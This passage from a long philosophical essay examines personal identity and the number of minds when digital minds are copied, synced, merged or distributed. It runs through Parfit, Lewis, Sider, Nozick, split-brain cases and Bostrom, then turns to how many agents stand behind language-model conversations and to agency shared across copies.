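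Parfit replies that ceasing to exist in this way is nothing like dying. He compares a man who regards division as death to one who thinks that taking a drug to double his years of life would be death. The only difference is that, after division, the extra years run at the same time. In a later paper, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), he admits that many people will still feel that if nobody alive will be them, this can't be as good as surviving. He thinks they feel this because they believe there is more to personal identity than there is.

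### Sharing a past

In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) defends an account that tries to keep the common-sense belief that identity matters. On this account, a person consists of short-lived *stages*, and two people can share their early stages, just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. If the Earth and Mars copies are two people now, they were two people all along, and they shared every thought before the copying. No single earlier person was identical to both of them, so the transitivity problem doesn't arise.

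The number of people in a room then depends on the future. If the operators start a sixth copy from the saved state in a hundred years, six people were present on the day of the copying, not five. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, asks whether the second person was hiding under the bed, and why two people of 150 pounds don't weigh 300 pounds together. Lewis can answer that they share a single stage, and so a single weight. He also thinks we can fairly count them as one while they share it, just as we would tell a walker that she has one road to cross where two roads run together. But Sider thinks the walker wants to know about stretches of road, while counting people means counting how many distinct people there are.

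Parfit has another objection, about a case where the Mars copy dies soon after the copying while the Earth copy lives for many years. Before the copying, both wanted to live. Lewis says that both got what they wanted, because later stages continue the stage that had the wish. Parfit objects that, for the one who dies on Mars, the wrong person survived. Lewis replies that people who share every thought can't each wish for their own survival alone. They can wish that at least one of them survives, which he calls the weak desire, or that all of them do, which he calls the strong desire, and in this case the weak desire is fulfilled. But Sider points out that if a man in a coma will be tortured when he wakes, that is bad for him even though he can't wish for anything now. So what matters to a person doesn't seem to depend on what that person is able to want.

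Sider keeps the stages but says that each of us *is* a stage. "She was once a child" means that an earlier stage, linked to the present one in the right way, was a child. Before the copying there is one person, who can truly say "I will be on Earth" and also "I will be on Mars", but not "I will be on both planets at once", just as tomorrow might be dry all day and might be wet all day, but can't be both. After the copying there are two people, and each *was* the earlier one. It doesn't follow that the copies are the same person, because "was" expresses a link between stages rather than identity.

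The philosopher John Perry had objected to views of this kind because when I say I will do something, I mean that I will do it, not that somebody else of the same name will. Sider answers that I am the one who will do it, and that the later stage only explains why this is true. He admits that this explanation has a drawback. Counting people over long periods is also awkward if each lasts only an instant, so he allows that in some contexts "person" refers to a whole series of stages. Baber (2024) accepts that a stage theory gives one person before fission, two afterwards, and no answer to how many there were all along.

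### Letting identity branch

*Psychological branching identity*, a theory designed for uploading, holds that consciousness continues in any copy that receives at least half of the original's psychological structure. The threshold is based on patients who lose half their brain and appear to remain the same conscious person. The copies then have different experiences and become different selves, but each continues the original. The theory's main attraction is that whether one copy continues the original never depends on whether another copy exists.

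An obvious objection is that one thing can't be two things. Defenders answer that they mean continuity of consciousness, which can have more than one successor. That removes the contradiction but brings the theory close to Parfit's, since both say that one person can continue as two different people. The threshold is also hard to defend, because a copy with 51% of somebody's mind would continue that person's consciousness and a copy with 49% would not. Defenders treat the figure as provisional until there is a better theory of consciousness.

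### Picking one copy

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed the *closest continuer* theory, on which a later person is you if they continue you closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. If two people tie for closest, neither is you. If staying on the same hardware makes a copy a closer continuer, the Earth copy that never stopped running is the original person and the others are new people. If a fire had destroyed the Earth copy and its hardware on the day of the copying, the Mars copy might have been the original person instead.

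It is hard to believe that the Mars copy's identity could depend on a fire on another planet. Defenders can reply that we already think this way about clubs. If half the members of a chess club move to another city and start meeting there, they have founded a new club, but if the old one has closed, they may have kept it going. However, people care much less about whether a club is the same one than about whether they will be alive.

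Pruss (2025) argues in *Memory theories of personal identity and faster-than-light dependence* that relativity makes the difficulty worse. Suppose a machine saves Alice's memories on Tuesday, a car crash destroys her head on Wednesday, and doctors put the memories into a fresh brain on Thursday. If memory determines who someone is, Alice wakes up on Thursday. If two fresh brains receive the memories, a simple rule is that she wakes up in whichever received them first. But if neither transfer could have influenced the other, as with the two purchases from the shared bank account, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first.

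Suppose an accident destroys a digital mind, the operators on Earth restart it from its saved state, and the Centauri station starts another copy from the same state two years later by Earth's calendar. For passengers flying from Earth to Alpha Centauri at half the speed of light, the Centauri copy started first. Relativity gives no reason to prefer either calendar, and the order is just as ambiguous for any start at Alpha Centauri less than 4.4 years before or after the one on Earth. Pruss finds it plausible to treat such cases as ties in which Alice doesn't survive. But then whether Alice wakes up in a laboratory on Earth depends on what somebody did four light years away, even though no signal could have reached Earth by then. Parfit's rule against branching has a similar problem, because it depends on whether two people are alive at the same time.

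Defenders have several possible answers:

- They can point out that no signal travels faster than light here. If a man dies on Mars, his wife on Earth becomes a widow before the news can reach her, and nothing about her body changes. This works if being Alice is a status like being a widow. It is much less convincing if being Alice is the difference between living and dying.
- They can ignore any rival too far away for news of it to have arrived. Both copies would then be Alice, and so they would have to be each other.
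- They can stop picking a winner. Lewis, Sider and the branching theory all give the two copies the same standing, whichever started first.

Parfit considers the dependence harmless because he thinks nothing important depends on identity. So Pruss's argument is most damaging to theories on which only one of the copies survives.

### Bodies and hardware

Some philosophers think that a human person is an organism and lasts as long as the organism does. If so, no digital copy could be the person whose brain was scanned, and there is no question of which copy is that person. The usual objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if surgeons put your brain into someone else's head, this view implies that the other person gets a new brain and you stay behind with an empty skull. Defenders of the view generally concede that this sounds wrong, but they think their opponents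 have a worse problem. An organism in your chair seems to be thinking your thoughts, so if you aren't that organism, there are two thinkers in the chair. Opponents reply either that organisms don't think or that the word "I" refers only to the person.

Even if human people are organisms, people of other kinds may not be, so this view doesn't settle what happens when someone copies a digital mind. If a digital mind is its hardware, the copy on the old machine is the original, but moving a mind to another machine would kill it. That would be odd, because operators can move a running program as routine maintenance without interrupting it in any way it would notice.

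| View | Before the copying | After the copying |
|---|---|---|
| One person in two places | One person | The same person, with two bodies |
| Survival without identity | One person | Two people, neither of whom is the earlier one |
| Shared stages | Two people who share everything | The same two people, now apart |
| People as stages | One person | Two people, each of whom was the earlier one |
| Branching identity | One person | Two selves, both continuing the earlier one |
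| Closest continuer | One person | The earlier person and a new one, or two new people |
| People as organisms | One human being | The same human being, if still alive, and two digital minds |

The table counts only the Earth and Mars copies, and the last row assumes that they came from a brain scan. The views differ on how the copies are related to the person who existed before the copying, but the copies are now one person only on the first view. On all the others, the Mars copy would be telling another person if it sent Wim's secret to Earth.

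### What sharing memories changes

Psychological connectedness comes in degrees, so on Parfit's view it matters how often the copies share their memories. Suppose each copy starts with thirty years of memories and forgets nothing. A century later, just before their next exchange, they would compare as follows.

| How often they exchange all new memories | What each remembers | Share of it that the other also has |
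|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 230 years' worth | Over 99.9999% |
| Every year | 229 years' worth | 99.6% |
| Once a century | 130 years' worth | 23% |

Copies that sync hourly resemble the divided mind in Parfit's exam example. Copies that sync yearly are closer to his imaginary beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. Each of those beings lives only half a year, so "I" would cover too short a time for everything we use it for, and they would also need to talk about past and future selves. Copies that synced once a century would have little in common except an ancestor. Parfit thinks speakers can choose when to stop saying "I" and start saying "an earlier self", as long as everyone agrees on the facts. Anyone who thinks identity is all or nothing has to say how often copies must sync to remain one person, and there is no obvious cutoff.

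The percentages cover only memories, but connectedness also includes intentions and character. Copies that exchange every memory may still differ in how much they care about Wim.

The links also run only forwards in time, so each copy continues only an older version of the other, however good the connection. If an update leaves Mars at noon and reaches Earth at 12:12, the Earth copy at 12:12 is a partial successor of the Mars copy at noon, but not of the Mars copy at 12:12.

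Can the Earth copy *remember* the evening with Wim after receiving the update? In ordinary speech people remember only their own experiences, so the answer seems to depend on whether the copies are one person. That would make it circular to use memory to decide who is who. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker avoided the circle with the idea of *quasi-memory*. As Parfit defines it, I quasi-remember an experience if

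- I have a belief about it that seems, from the inside, like a memory
- somebody did have the experience
- my belief depends on the experience in the way that a memory would.

A memory written directly into the Earth copy's state might qualify, but a written report of the evening wouldn't, because reading it doesn't feel like remembering. Philosophers disagree about whether copying a state from one brain to another creates the right sort of dependence. Shoemaker thought a person could move to another body this way, and Peter Unger thought they couldn't.

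All memories are quasi-memories, including those that both copies have of life before the copying. When a memory arrives in an update, the receiver has to ask whose experience it was. Parfit expects that people who knew they had other people's memories would think "someone, probably I, did that" instead of "I did that". If the update weren't labeled with whose memory it was, the Earth copy could easily believe that it had made the other copy's promise itself.

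Updates that send only the differences between copies create a separate puzzle. In *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, a draft whose arguments he doesn't find entirely convincing, Pruss (2006) imagines a machine that compares two brains bit by bit, overwrites the first brain's bit with the second's wherever they differ, and destroys the second brain as it goes. If the brains are very different, a psychological theory implies that the second person ends up in the first one's head. If they match throughout, the machine leaves the first brain unchanged, and it seems absurd to say that the first person has gone. Yet in both cases the result depends only on the second brain. An update that overwrites the Earth copy with the Mars copy's state, but skips every block that already matches, works the same way.

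Pruss takes this as evidence against psychological theories, because they can't give a consistent account of the kind of dependence a quasi-memory needs. A follower of Parfit could answer that when two minds match completely, there is no further fact about which one the result continues. Pruss thinks this answer misses something, because if he were sentenced to death, it wouldn't calm his fears to learn that an exact twin on a distant planet would live.

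### When a copy is lost

Suppose the Mars copy saves its state at midnight, an accident destroys it at six the next evening, and the operators start a new copy from the midnight state. Lewis discusses a similar kind of survival insurance from Justin Leiber's book *Beyond Rejection*. On his account, two people shared their stages until midnight, and one died at six while the other woke up afterwards. He thinks that anyone who would be content with such insurance must mainly have the weak desire, that at least one of them survives.

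The accident on Mars appears to have been a death, though nearly all of the dead person's memories, plans and character carry on in the new copy. A drug that erased the Mars copy's last eighteen hours of memories would have left the same mind in the same place, but that mind's beliefs and character would have come from the copy as it was at six o'clock. Nothing about the new copy comes from the old one as it was at six. Both continue the mind that existed at midnight, and neither continues the other. So by Parfit's definition the destroyed copy has no successor, by Sider's it could not have truly said "I will be the new copy", and on the branching theory one branch has ended.

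How much is lost when a copy is destroyed depends on the time since its last update, not on its distance. If the Centauri copy sends its memories to Earth continuously, everything it sent before an accident will still reach the Earth copies, with the last of it arriving 4.4 years later. If it sends them once a century, an accident could destroy a hundred years of someone's life, which would be much more like an ordinary death.

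### When two copies merge

If the Earth and Mars copies overcame the technical obstacles and merged, the resulting mind would quasi-remember both lives. Parfit calls this *fusion*, and expects compatible wishes to combine and incompatible ones to weaken or cancel out. Someone who always votes Labour and someone who always votes Conservative would fuse into a floating voter. Similarly, if the Mars copy puts loyalty above candour and the Earth copy does the reverse, the merged mind might have no firm view about keeping secrets.

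Parfit thinks fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly death. Many people welcome treatments that change some of their traits, and he says only the "very self-satisfied" would think of this as dying. Two people could also choose each other carefully before fusing, as they would before marrying, and perhaps try a temporary fusion first. So a copy seems to survive to a lesser degree if the merged mind keeps less of the copy's character and fewer of its aims.

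On Lewis's account, both copies survive a merge. In the lecture notes *Survival and Identity*, Uzquiano describes how two earlier stages lead to a single later one, so two people who were separate come to share their later stages. For Sider, the merged person was the Earth copy and was also the Mars copy. Under a closest continuer theory, only the copy that contributed more would survive, and if both contributed equally, neither would. That is hard to accept for copies that merge often, because a pair that merged every night and contributed equally would die each time.

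### Promises, guilt and property

Parfit suggests that we could redefine promising and responsibility, as Shoemaker redefined memory, so that they no longer assume a single continuing person. He doesn't work out the details, but the content of a promise often settles who has to do what. If the mind promised before the copying to visit a friend on Sundays, only one copy needs to visit. If it promised to keep a secret, all five copies must keep it. If it borrowed $100, the lender should get back $100, not $500.

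A mind can also make plans for its copies. It might intend to continue its career as one copy and try something new as another. But Parfit notes that it can't escape a conflict between duty and desire by giving the duty to one copy and the pleasure to the other, since the copy with the duty would face the same conflict.

If a mind owns a house and is then copied, theories of identity differ on who owns the house. Lewis's account implies that the copies owned it jointly all along, while on a closest continuer theory the Earth copy might own all of it. Parfit's view doesn't settle the question, because neither copy is the person who bought the house. It would be safer for the mind to decide how to divide its property before the copying, since the copies might disagree afterward.

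If the mind stole something the day before the copying, each copy remembers the theft and has the character that led to it, so each is connected to the thief as an ordinary thief is to himself a day later. The existence of the other copies doesn't seem to excuse any of them. But if the Mars copy steals something after the copying, the Earth copy may receive the memory and even feel guilty, but it never intended or carried out the theft. If responsibility weakens with connectedness, though, a guilty copy could reduce its blame by deleting its memories, so a court would need some other test as well.

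Wim probably wasn't thinking about personal identity when he asked the Mars copy to tell nobody. If he knew that it shared its memories with Earth every night, he may have meant nobody except the other copies. If he didn't know, it should have told him before it promised. If an accident destroys the Mars copy and the operators start a new one from a state saved after the promise, Wim can reasonably expect the new copy to keep his secret, even if the copy that made the promise was a different person.

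## When do linked copies make up one mind?

Theories of personal identity are mostly about what connects a mind to its own past. Linked copies also raise the question of how many minds there are at a single moment. Two copies that never communicate are presumably two minds, and the halves of a healthy brain presumably belong to one. If engineers added connections between two copies one at a time, until the copies were as closely linked as those halves, the number of minds would have to change at some point, but it's hard to say where.

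### A ship and 200 robots

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, explore the question with a version of Schwitzgebel and Herrmann's group mind, here called Aleph, which has 200 robots on a planet and a computer in orbit. The idea comes from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that computers can think and be conscious much as people can, and that what matters is how the parts process information. On these assumptions, the number of minds depends on where the thinking happens and what the signals are like.

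| Where the thinking happens | What the signals are like | Number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| Only in Aleph | The robots send raw sound and pictures | 1 |
| Only in the robots | Aleph just passes messages on | 200 |
| In both | Thin, so the receiver has to interpret them before acting on them | 201 |
| In both | So fast and rich that it hardly matters where a step happens | 1 |
| In both | Somewhere in between | No definite number |

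To show how the last row might work, they imagine twenty robots looking at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that half the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70% are. Aleph could side with the majority or take the average, 54%. It then sends its verdict back to the robots, and the four dissenters might adopt it or settle on something like 60%.

Decisions could work in a similar way. For example, a robot might form a plan to pick one flower, with a strength of 3.4, while Aleph sends it a plan to pick another, with a strength of 2.6. The robot would follow its own plan, but only because that plan is stronger. Aleph might also remember something by using a record without being able to tell whether it came from a robot's internal storage, from writing on a robot's body, or from a cabin on the planet.

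Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that they keep slipping into picturing either separate minds that talk to each other or a single mind with many parts, and they ask the reader to resist both pictures. When Aleph checks what a robot believes about the flowers, it is examining its own mind if the two are one mind, and asking someone else if they are separate minds. In the in-between case, it may not definitely be doing either.

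The number of minds matters in practice. If Aleph tells a robot to throw itself into a volcano and it obeys, that could be one person's suicide at another's command, or it could be more like a person sacrificing a limb. If a robot makes a promise, it may be unclear who has promised. If the five copies had been linked like this, it would also be unclear whether Wim had told his secret to one mind or to five.

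### Does the number have to be definite?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that if two minds become one when connected closely enough, and if closeness comes in degrees, then engineers could build a long series of systems, each slightly more connected than the last. It would be surprising if a single extra bit of connection turned 201 minds into one, so somewhere in the series there should be systems with no definite number of minds. This differs from the vagueness of dying, where the question is whether anybody is there at all, because Aleph and the robots are definitely at least one person.

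Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider three ways to resist this conclusion. On the *Body View*, each body is one person, so there are 201 people however closely the bodies are linked. They simply assume this view is false, because they are interested in people as thinkers. They treat gaps in space as irrelevant if signals cross them "without meaningful delay".

According to the *Phase Transition View*, the system would change suddenly as the connections increased, just as water turns to ice at 0 °C. One reply is that this might happen in some systems, but there is no reason to expect it in every possible design, or to expect the change to come exactly where 201 minds become one.

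That reply seems right for minds in general, but brain-like minds may be more prone to sudden changes than it suggests. If attention arises from competition between areas of the brain, as Sotala and Valpola assume, then slightly strengthening the link between two copies might make them go from attending to different things to nearly always attending to the same thing. But their memories and decisions might become unified at other link strengths, so it could still be hard to say whether some linked copies are one mind or two.

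According to *Discrete Phenomenal Realism*, the machinery changes gradually but experience doesn't. Either there is something it is like to be a particular robot or there isn't, so the number of subjects is always a whole number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that two systems could then differ by one bit of connection and behave almost identically, although one contained 201 streams of experience and the other contained one. Nobody in the system would report having just split or merged.

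They also describe a case that is awkward for this view. Two robots do most of their thinking in a shared box that hovers between them, and each does a little more in its own body. Defenders could say that two subjects literally share the experiences produced in the box, or that the box produces every experience twice, once for each robot. In a further version, all 200 robots share 999,999 experiences this way, and each has one of its own, such as a faint circle at the edge of its vision. A prankster can switch off only those private experiences.

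If the switch turns 200 minds into one, the number of minds changes enormously while what anyone experiences barely changes. If there are still 200, nothing in their experience distinguishes them, and the same processors produce all of it. Both results are strange, but neither is contradictory. Someone who is certain that experience can't be vague could accept one of them, so the argument makes this view harder to accept but doesn't refute it.

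### When the signals are slow

The assumption that delays are too short to matter doesn't hold for distant copies. If Aleph were on Earth and the robots were on Mars, twelve light-minutes away, its plan for which flower to pick would reach a robot at least 24 minutes after the robot reported seeing the flowers. However much information the signals carried, they would arrive too late to be part of the robot's decision. For anything that takes only a few minutes, the robots would be separate minds that receive delayed advice.

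Slower decisions could involve more back-and-forth. By Sandberg's figures, a signal could cross the brain and return about 150 times in the roughly 0.3 seconds a human mind takes to act as a whole. The table shows how long 150 round trips would take elsewhere.

| Between | One round trip | 150 round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of a brain | 0.002 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| A planet and a ship 1,000 km above it | 0.007 seconds | 1 second |
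| Earth and the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 6.5 minutes |
| Earth and Mars | 24 minutes | 2.5 days |
| Earth and Alpha Centauri | 8.8 years | 1,320 years |

Nobody knows how many exchanges a unified decision needs, so these times only give a sense of scale. But they suggest the number of minds might depend on the timescale. The Earth and Mars copies would be separate minds while one was talking to Wim, though they might come closer to being one mind during a year spent deciding whether to leave the solar system.

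Frequent messages wouldn't be enough to make the copies one mind, because the staff of a large company also exchange thousands of messages while making a decision. By Schwitzgebel and Nelson's standard, the signals would have to change the other copy's leanings directly, rather than give it a report to consider. Even then, each copy would keep having its own thoughts between messages, so any slow mind they formed together would exist alongside their separate, faster ones.

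Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that it isn't unreasonable to think the United States has a stream of consciousness of its own, in addition to those of its citizens. One worry is that Luxembourg, Microsoft and eventually a single university would then have to be conscious too. In reply, Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest in their paper that consciousness may fade gradually as groups become less like a single interconnected mind. The same might be true of copies as they move farther apart.

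### Two halves of a brain

The closest thing to an experiment on this question comes from surgery for severe epilepsy, in which doctors sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In the best-known tests of these "split-brain" patients, an experimenter briefly shows a picture on the patient's left, where only the right half of the brain can see it. The patient, whose speech comes from the left half, says there was nothing there. Yet the left hand, which the right half controls, can pick out the matching object.

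Other results suggest less division. In some later tests, patients could report an object on either side and respond with either hand, but they couldn't compare two objects on opposite sides. In everyday life they mostly behave like anyone else.

In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter thinks a split-brain patient has two thinkers but is one person. She calls the thinkers L and R, after the left and right halves of the brain. L does the talking and says "I" about anything the body does, including actions that R began. L may ask, "Why did I do that?", but never tells the experimenter to ask the other half.

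Schechter explains this by how people normally tell themselves apart from others. A person feels one body from the inside and moves it directly, but only observes other bodies. L and R feel and move the same body, so neither can tell itself apart from the other this way, and R can't feel embarrassed in front of L. Schechter argues that being a person requires being able to think of oneself as the object of someone else's thoughts. L and R can do this with everyone except each other, so she concludes that together they are one person.

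An obvious objection is that L never notices R because there is no R, only one patient with a damaged brain. The philosopher Tim Bayne proposes that split-brain patients have one stream of consciousness, which switches between the halves of the brain. Schechter asks how L would notice a second thinker. L would find its body doing things it hadn't intended, but people with addictions experience that too, and they conclude that something is wrong with them. Split-brain patients had also spent years having seizures they couldn't control, and knew they had just had brain surgery.

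In a comment on The Brains Blog, Luke Roelofs points out that some people are easily persuaded that another intelligence is moving their body, as with Ouija boards. At least a few split-brain patients should be like this, so one might expect some of them to start suspecting that another mind shares their body.

On Schechter's account, whether two thinkers are one person depends on whether they can tell themselves apart as well as on how much they communicate. The Earth and Mars copies can do this easily because they have different bodies and surroundings, and a better link might not change that. Two copies that took turns controlling one robot might be one person even if they shared fewer thoughts.

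In 2025, researchers reported that when surgeons cut only part of the bundle of fibres connecting the brain's two halves, a small remnant was enough to keep the halves integrated. Few people have had this surgery, so evidence of this kind comes from very small groups. But if the result is right, a mind can stay unified with much less bandwidth between its halves than a healthy brain has.

As a rough estimate, suppose that each of the roughly 200 million fibres carries ten bits per second. The whole bundle would then carry two billion bits per second, and a remnant one-hundredth the size would carry 20 million. If these guesses are roughly right, the Mars link described earlier, which carries 25 million bits per second, could carry as much as the remnant, but each signal would take at least three minutes to arrive instead of a few thousandths of a second.

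This comparison has limits. Pathways lower in the brain still connect the halves after the surgery, and both halves receive information from the same body. The halves also developed together, so each learned to interpret the other's signals, whereas copies might lose that ability as they diverged. Passing a test of integration also doesn't prove there is only one stream of experience.

### Two minds in lockstep

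Two copies that match perfectly are not necessarily one mind. Bostrom describes two views of what happens when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. Under Duplication, there are two experiences that feel exactly alike. Under Unification, both brains produce a single experience. He treats the number of people as a separate question, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two people might share one.

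Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. If Unification were true, making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would be harmless if a brain in the resulting state already existed elsewhere. He adds that if the universe is infinite, as he thinks the evidence suggests, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nothing we do could cause new pain or pleasure.

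He also argues that Unification would undermine science. In a universe that large, some observers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 kelvins, and others get 3.1 because of some fault. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because correct readings are far more common than faulty ones. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of a reading occurs once, and correct readings are no longer more common.

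Suppose, then, that the two copies in the building on Earth live in identical virtual worlds and match bit for bit. If both learn that Wim is ill, Duplication implies that their grief happens twice. But it doesn't follow that matching machines always contain two minds. Bostrom shows this by imagining a computer, built from copper wires, that runs a conscious program:

1. The computer runs normally, and there is one stream of experience.
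2. Someone imagines a line along the middle of every wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. Someone puts a thin sheet of insulation along that line, and does the same for every other component.
4. Someone moves the two halves apart. There are now two computers running the same program.

Bostrom thinks the second stream of experience begins when the insulation is added, because drawing an imaginary line can't create a mind, and moving two already insulated machines apart shouldn't create one either. Before the insulation is added, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards, each half works independently and could respond to different inputs in its own way.

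The halves were perfectly in sync before and after the insulation went in, but there was one stream of experience before and two after. So perfect synchronisation doesn't settle how many minds there are. On this account, the number depends on whether one half *could* do something different from the other.

Many people will find that hard to believe, because no current was crossing the line anyway. The insulation didn't change what happened in the wires, only what would have happened if something had gone wrong. Bostrom can reply that running a program always involves more than going through the right sequence of states. A machine that goes through them by luck isn't running the program, because it would have done the wrong thing with other inputs.

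If he is right, the way operators keep copies identical affects how many minds there are. Suppose three computers run the same mind, and whenever one produces a different result from the other two, the system replaces it with theirs. If they compare results after every tiny step, none can diverge for long enough to have a thought, and they resemble one machine with spare parts. If they compare only once an hour, each runs independently for an hour, which seems long enough for three streams of experience.

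Between these extremes, part of an experience might occur twice while the rest occurs once. Bostrom also considers leaky insulation, which lets signals through at random, and circuits that follow their program only with a certain probability. He suggests that these cases may involve a fractional number of minds, such as 0.85. He admits this sounds odd, but thinks it would be arbitrary for experience to appear all at once when the machinery behind it changes gradually. Someone could instead say, with Schwitzgebel and Nelson, that the number is indeterminate, but Bostrom thinks fractions might be a useful way to make our idea of a mind more precise.

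### Many conversations, one model

Companies already run many instances of the same language model, which share weights but hold separate conversations. Nobody has shown that any of these systems is conscious, but philosophers have begun to ask how many things users are talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls these things "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms mean only that their behaviour makes sense when interpreted as coming from beliefs and desires, a standard low enough that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat meets it.

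Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises the four candidates that Chalmers considers for what the user is talking to:

- The *model* is a set of weights. Chalmers rejects it because weights are only numbers, and they do nothing until a machine uses them.
- A *hardware instance* is a particular set of chips running the model. Each set handles many people's conversations, and the company can move a conversation to other chips without the user noticing.
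- A *virtual instance* is one continuing run of the model, whichever chips happen to be doing the work. But a company can also switch to a different model in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
- A *thread* is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers chooses this one.

Two conversations with the same model are therefore two quasi-agents, even if they run on the same chips. They resemble copies that started from the same saved state and never send each other updates. They have the same general knowledge and much the same character, but neither knows what the other's user has said. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which some people have one self at work and another at home, with separate memories.

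Congdon agrees that threads are the best of the four but doubts that they are as unified as Chalmers needs them to be. Many models send different tokens (words or pieces of words) through different parts of the network. An engineer could also alternate between two companies' models token by token, and Congdon expects that the answer would still make sense. If so, a coherent answer doesn't prove that one continuing thing produced it. Congdon suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the scale of single tokens.

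The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further and argues that the lasting companion people seem to meet in conversations with AI is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his reasons. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver, the next from Virginia and the next from Texas, with only a written record connecting them. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, who has read a transcript of your last visit but is still not the same person as the previous doctor.

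Keeling and Street answer that two instances of a model are much more alike than two doctors. If the new doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the old one, the doctors would presumably be psychologically continuous. A machine that takes over a conversation also normally processes the whole text again with the same weights. This recreates nearly the same internal activity as in the earlier machine, whereas a doctor can't recreate a colleague's thoughts by reading notes. This defence is weaker when the company switches models partway through the conversation.

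Keeling and Street's larger claim is that the companion is a *character* that exists in the conversation, not inside any one machine, so Birch is looking for it in the wrong place. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, which holds that a pattern is real if describing it gives a shorter way to predict what will happen than listing every physical detail would. If the easiest way to predict a chatbot's replies is to suppose that it wants to help and remembers being told off for condescension, on this view it really has those mental states.

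The paper tests the idea against two other cases. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball, Wilson. Supposing that Wilson has wishes predicts nothing, and two people guessing separately what Wilson wants would have no reason to agree. A chatbot, unlike Wilson, answers back, so two people with different guesses about it can find out who is right. In the second case, a Dungeons & Dragons player acts the part of a ruthless queen. The queen's supposed wishes help to predict the game, but the player's wishes predict it better, including when the player steps out of the role, so there is no need to count the queen as another mind.

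A chatbot's character might be like the queen if the language model were a mind acting a part. Keeling and Street doubt this, because the model doesn't seem to have a unified psychology apart from its characters. They allow that simple characters, such as one created by telling the model to talk like a pirate, may not need a psychological explanation. A character can change gradually and remain the same character, but if a user tricks the model into abruptly behaving very differently, the user may have replaced that character with another.

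This is a good argument that characters are more than the user's projection, but it depends on Dennett's view of mental states, which many philosophers reject and which Keeling and Street don't try to prove. It also doesn't settle how many minds there are when a million people talk to the same default assistant. They say that a character exists only once a conversation brings it out, which suggests a million characters. But the shortest description that predicts all million conversations at once might be of a single character in many situations.

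### Which identity will a model accept?

Asking the models doesn't help much. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* describes an experiment from the paper *The Artificial Self*. The researchers began each conversation with instructions telling a model what it was, such as its weights or a stable character. They then showed it several other descriptions and asked how much it would like to switch to each. One description of the model as its weights contained deliberate contradictions, and the models consistently rated it lowest.

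The follow-up used six kinds of identity, including a single conversation, the collective of all running instances, and the whole line of a model's versions. Each had a coherent form and a contradictory one. Across 4,200 trials, five models rated each option from one to five. Every coherent identity scored higher on average than its contradictory counterpart, although the two never appeared together.

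But the models tolerated contradictions much more in the identity they had been given. A model with a contradictory identity rated that identity highest on average in 36 of 48 set-ups and second in the other 12. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this tolerance. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions, while Grok 4.3 noticed them in other identities but hardly ever in its own. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed them, though it sometimes judged them productive or dismissed them as a test. GPT-5.2 preferred a minimal description to all others.

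The follow-up was a quick study without error bars, but the effect of the instructions is clear enough to matter here. A model's answer that it is one conversation, or all of them, may only reflect what somebody told it at the start, so it is poor evidence about how many minds there are, or whether there are any. The same could be true of copies of a digital mind, whose operators might train them to say "we" or "I".

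None of this settles whether anything in these systems is conscious. Keeling and Street argue only that characters have minds in Dennett's sense, and leave open whether they experience anything. Birch thinks the lasting companion is an illusion, but takes seriously the possibility that there are brief flickers of consciousness each time the model processes text, or that there is a conscious "actor" behind all the characters.

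If the copies have any experience, its moral weight depends partly on how many subjects there are. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* contrasts the view that each conversation has its own subject, whose life could go well or badly, with the view that the subject is the underlying model. If a company closed a million conversations but kept running the model, it might end a million lives on the first view and none on the second.

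## Can separated copies act as one agent?

The five copies might act as one agent even if they are five people with separate streams of experience. Similarly, a company can buy a factory, sue a supplier and change its plans, although the people who run it have separate minds. Several philosophers have developed accounts of agency that allow separate people to form one agent, but they disagree about what unifies it.

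### One body, one point of view or one organisation

*Personal identity and the unity of agency* (Korsgaard, 1989) is a Kantian reply to Parfit. Korsgaard grants, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes you the same person as whoever has your body tomorrow, and looks for a practical reason to treat the two as one agent. If the halves of your brain sent contradictory orders to your limbs, your body would try to do two things at once and accomplish neither. The halves have to settle on one action because they share one body. Careers and friendships extend this unity over time, since you cannot pursue them without the cooperation of whoever has your body next year.

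The copies have five bodies, so they don't have to settle every disagreement. But Korsgaard thinks agents can be of different sizes. In her view, people who share a territory need a way to make decisions together, and they become a single agent, a state, when they adopt such a method and give its decisions authority. She also accepts that with different technology, the human body might not be the basic unit of action.

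On this account, how much the copies need to be one agent depends on what they share. The Earth and Mars copies have a joint bank account, and if they plan conflicting purchases, only one can go through. The Centauri copy runs its own station on its own power, and little it does in a given decade can interfere with anything on Earth, so it has much less need to belong to the same agent. The argument has a gap, though. Neighbours who share a driveway have to agree on how to use it, but that doesn't make them one agent in the rest of their lives.

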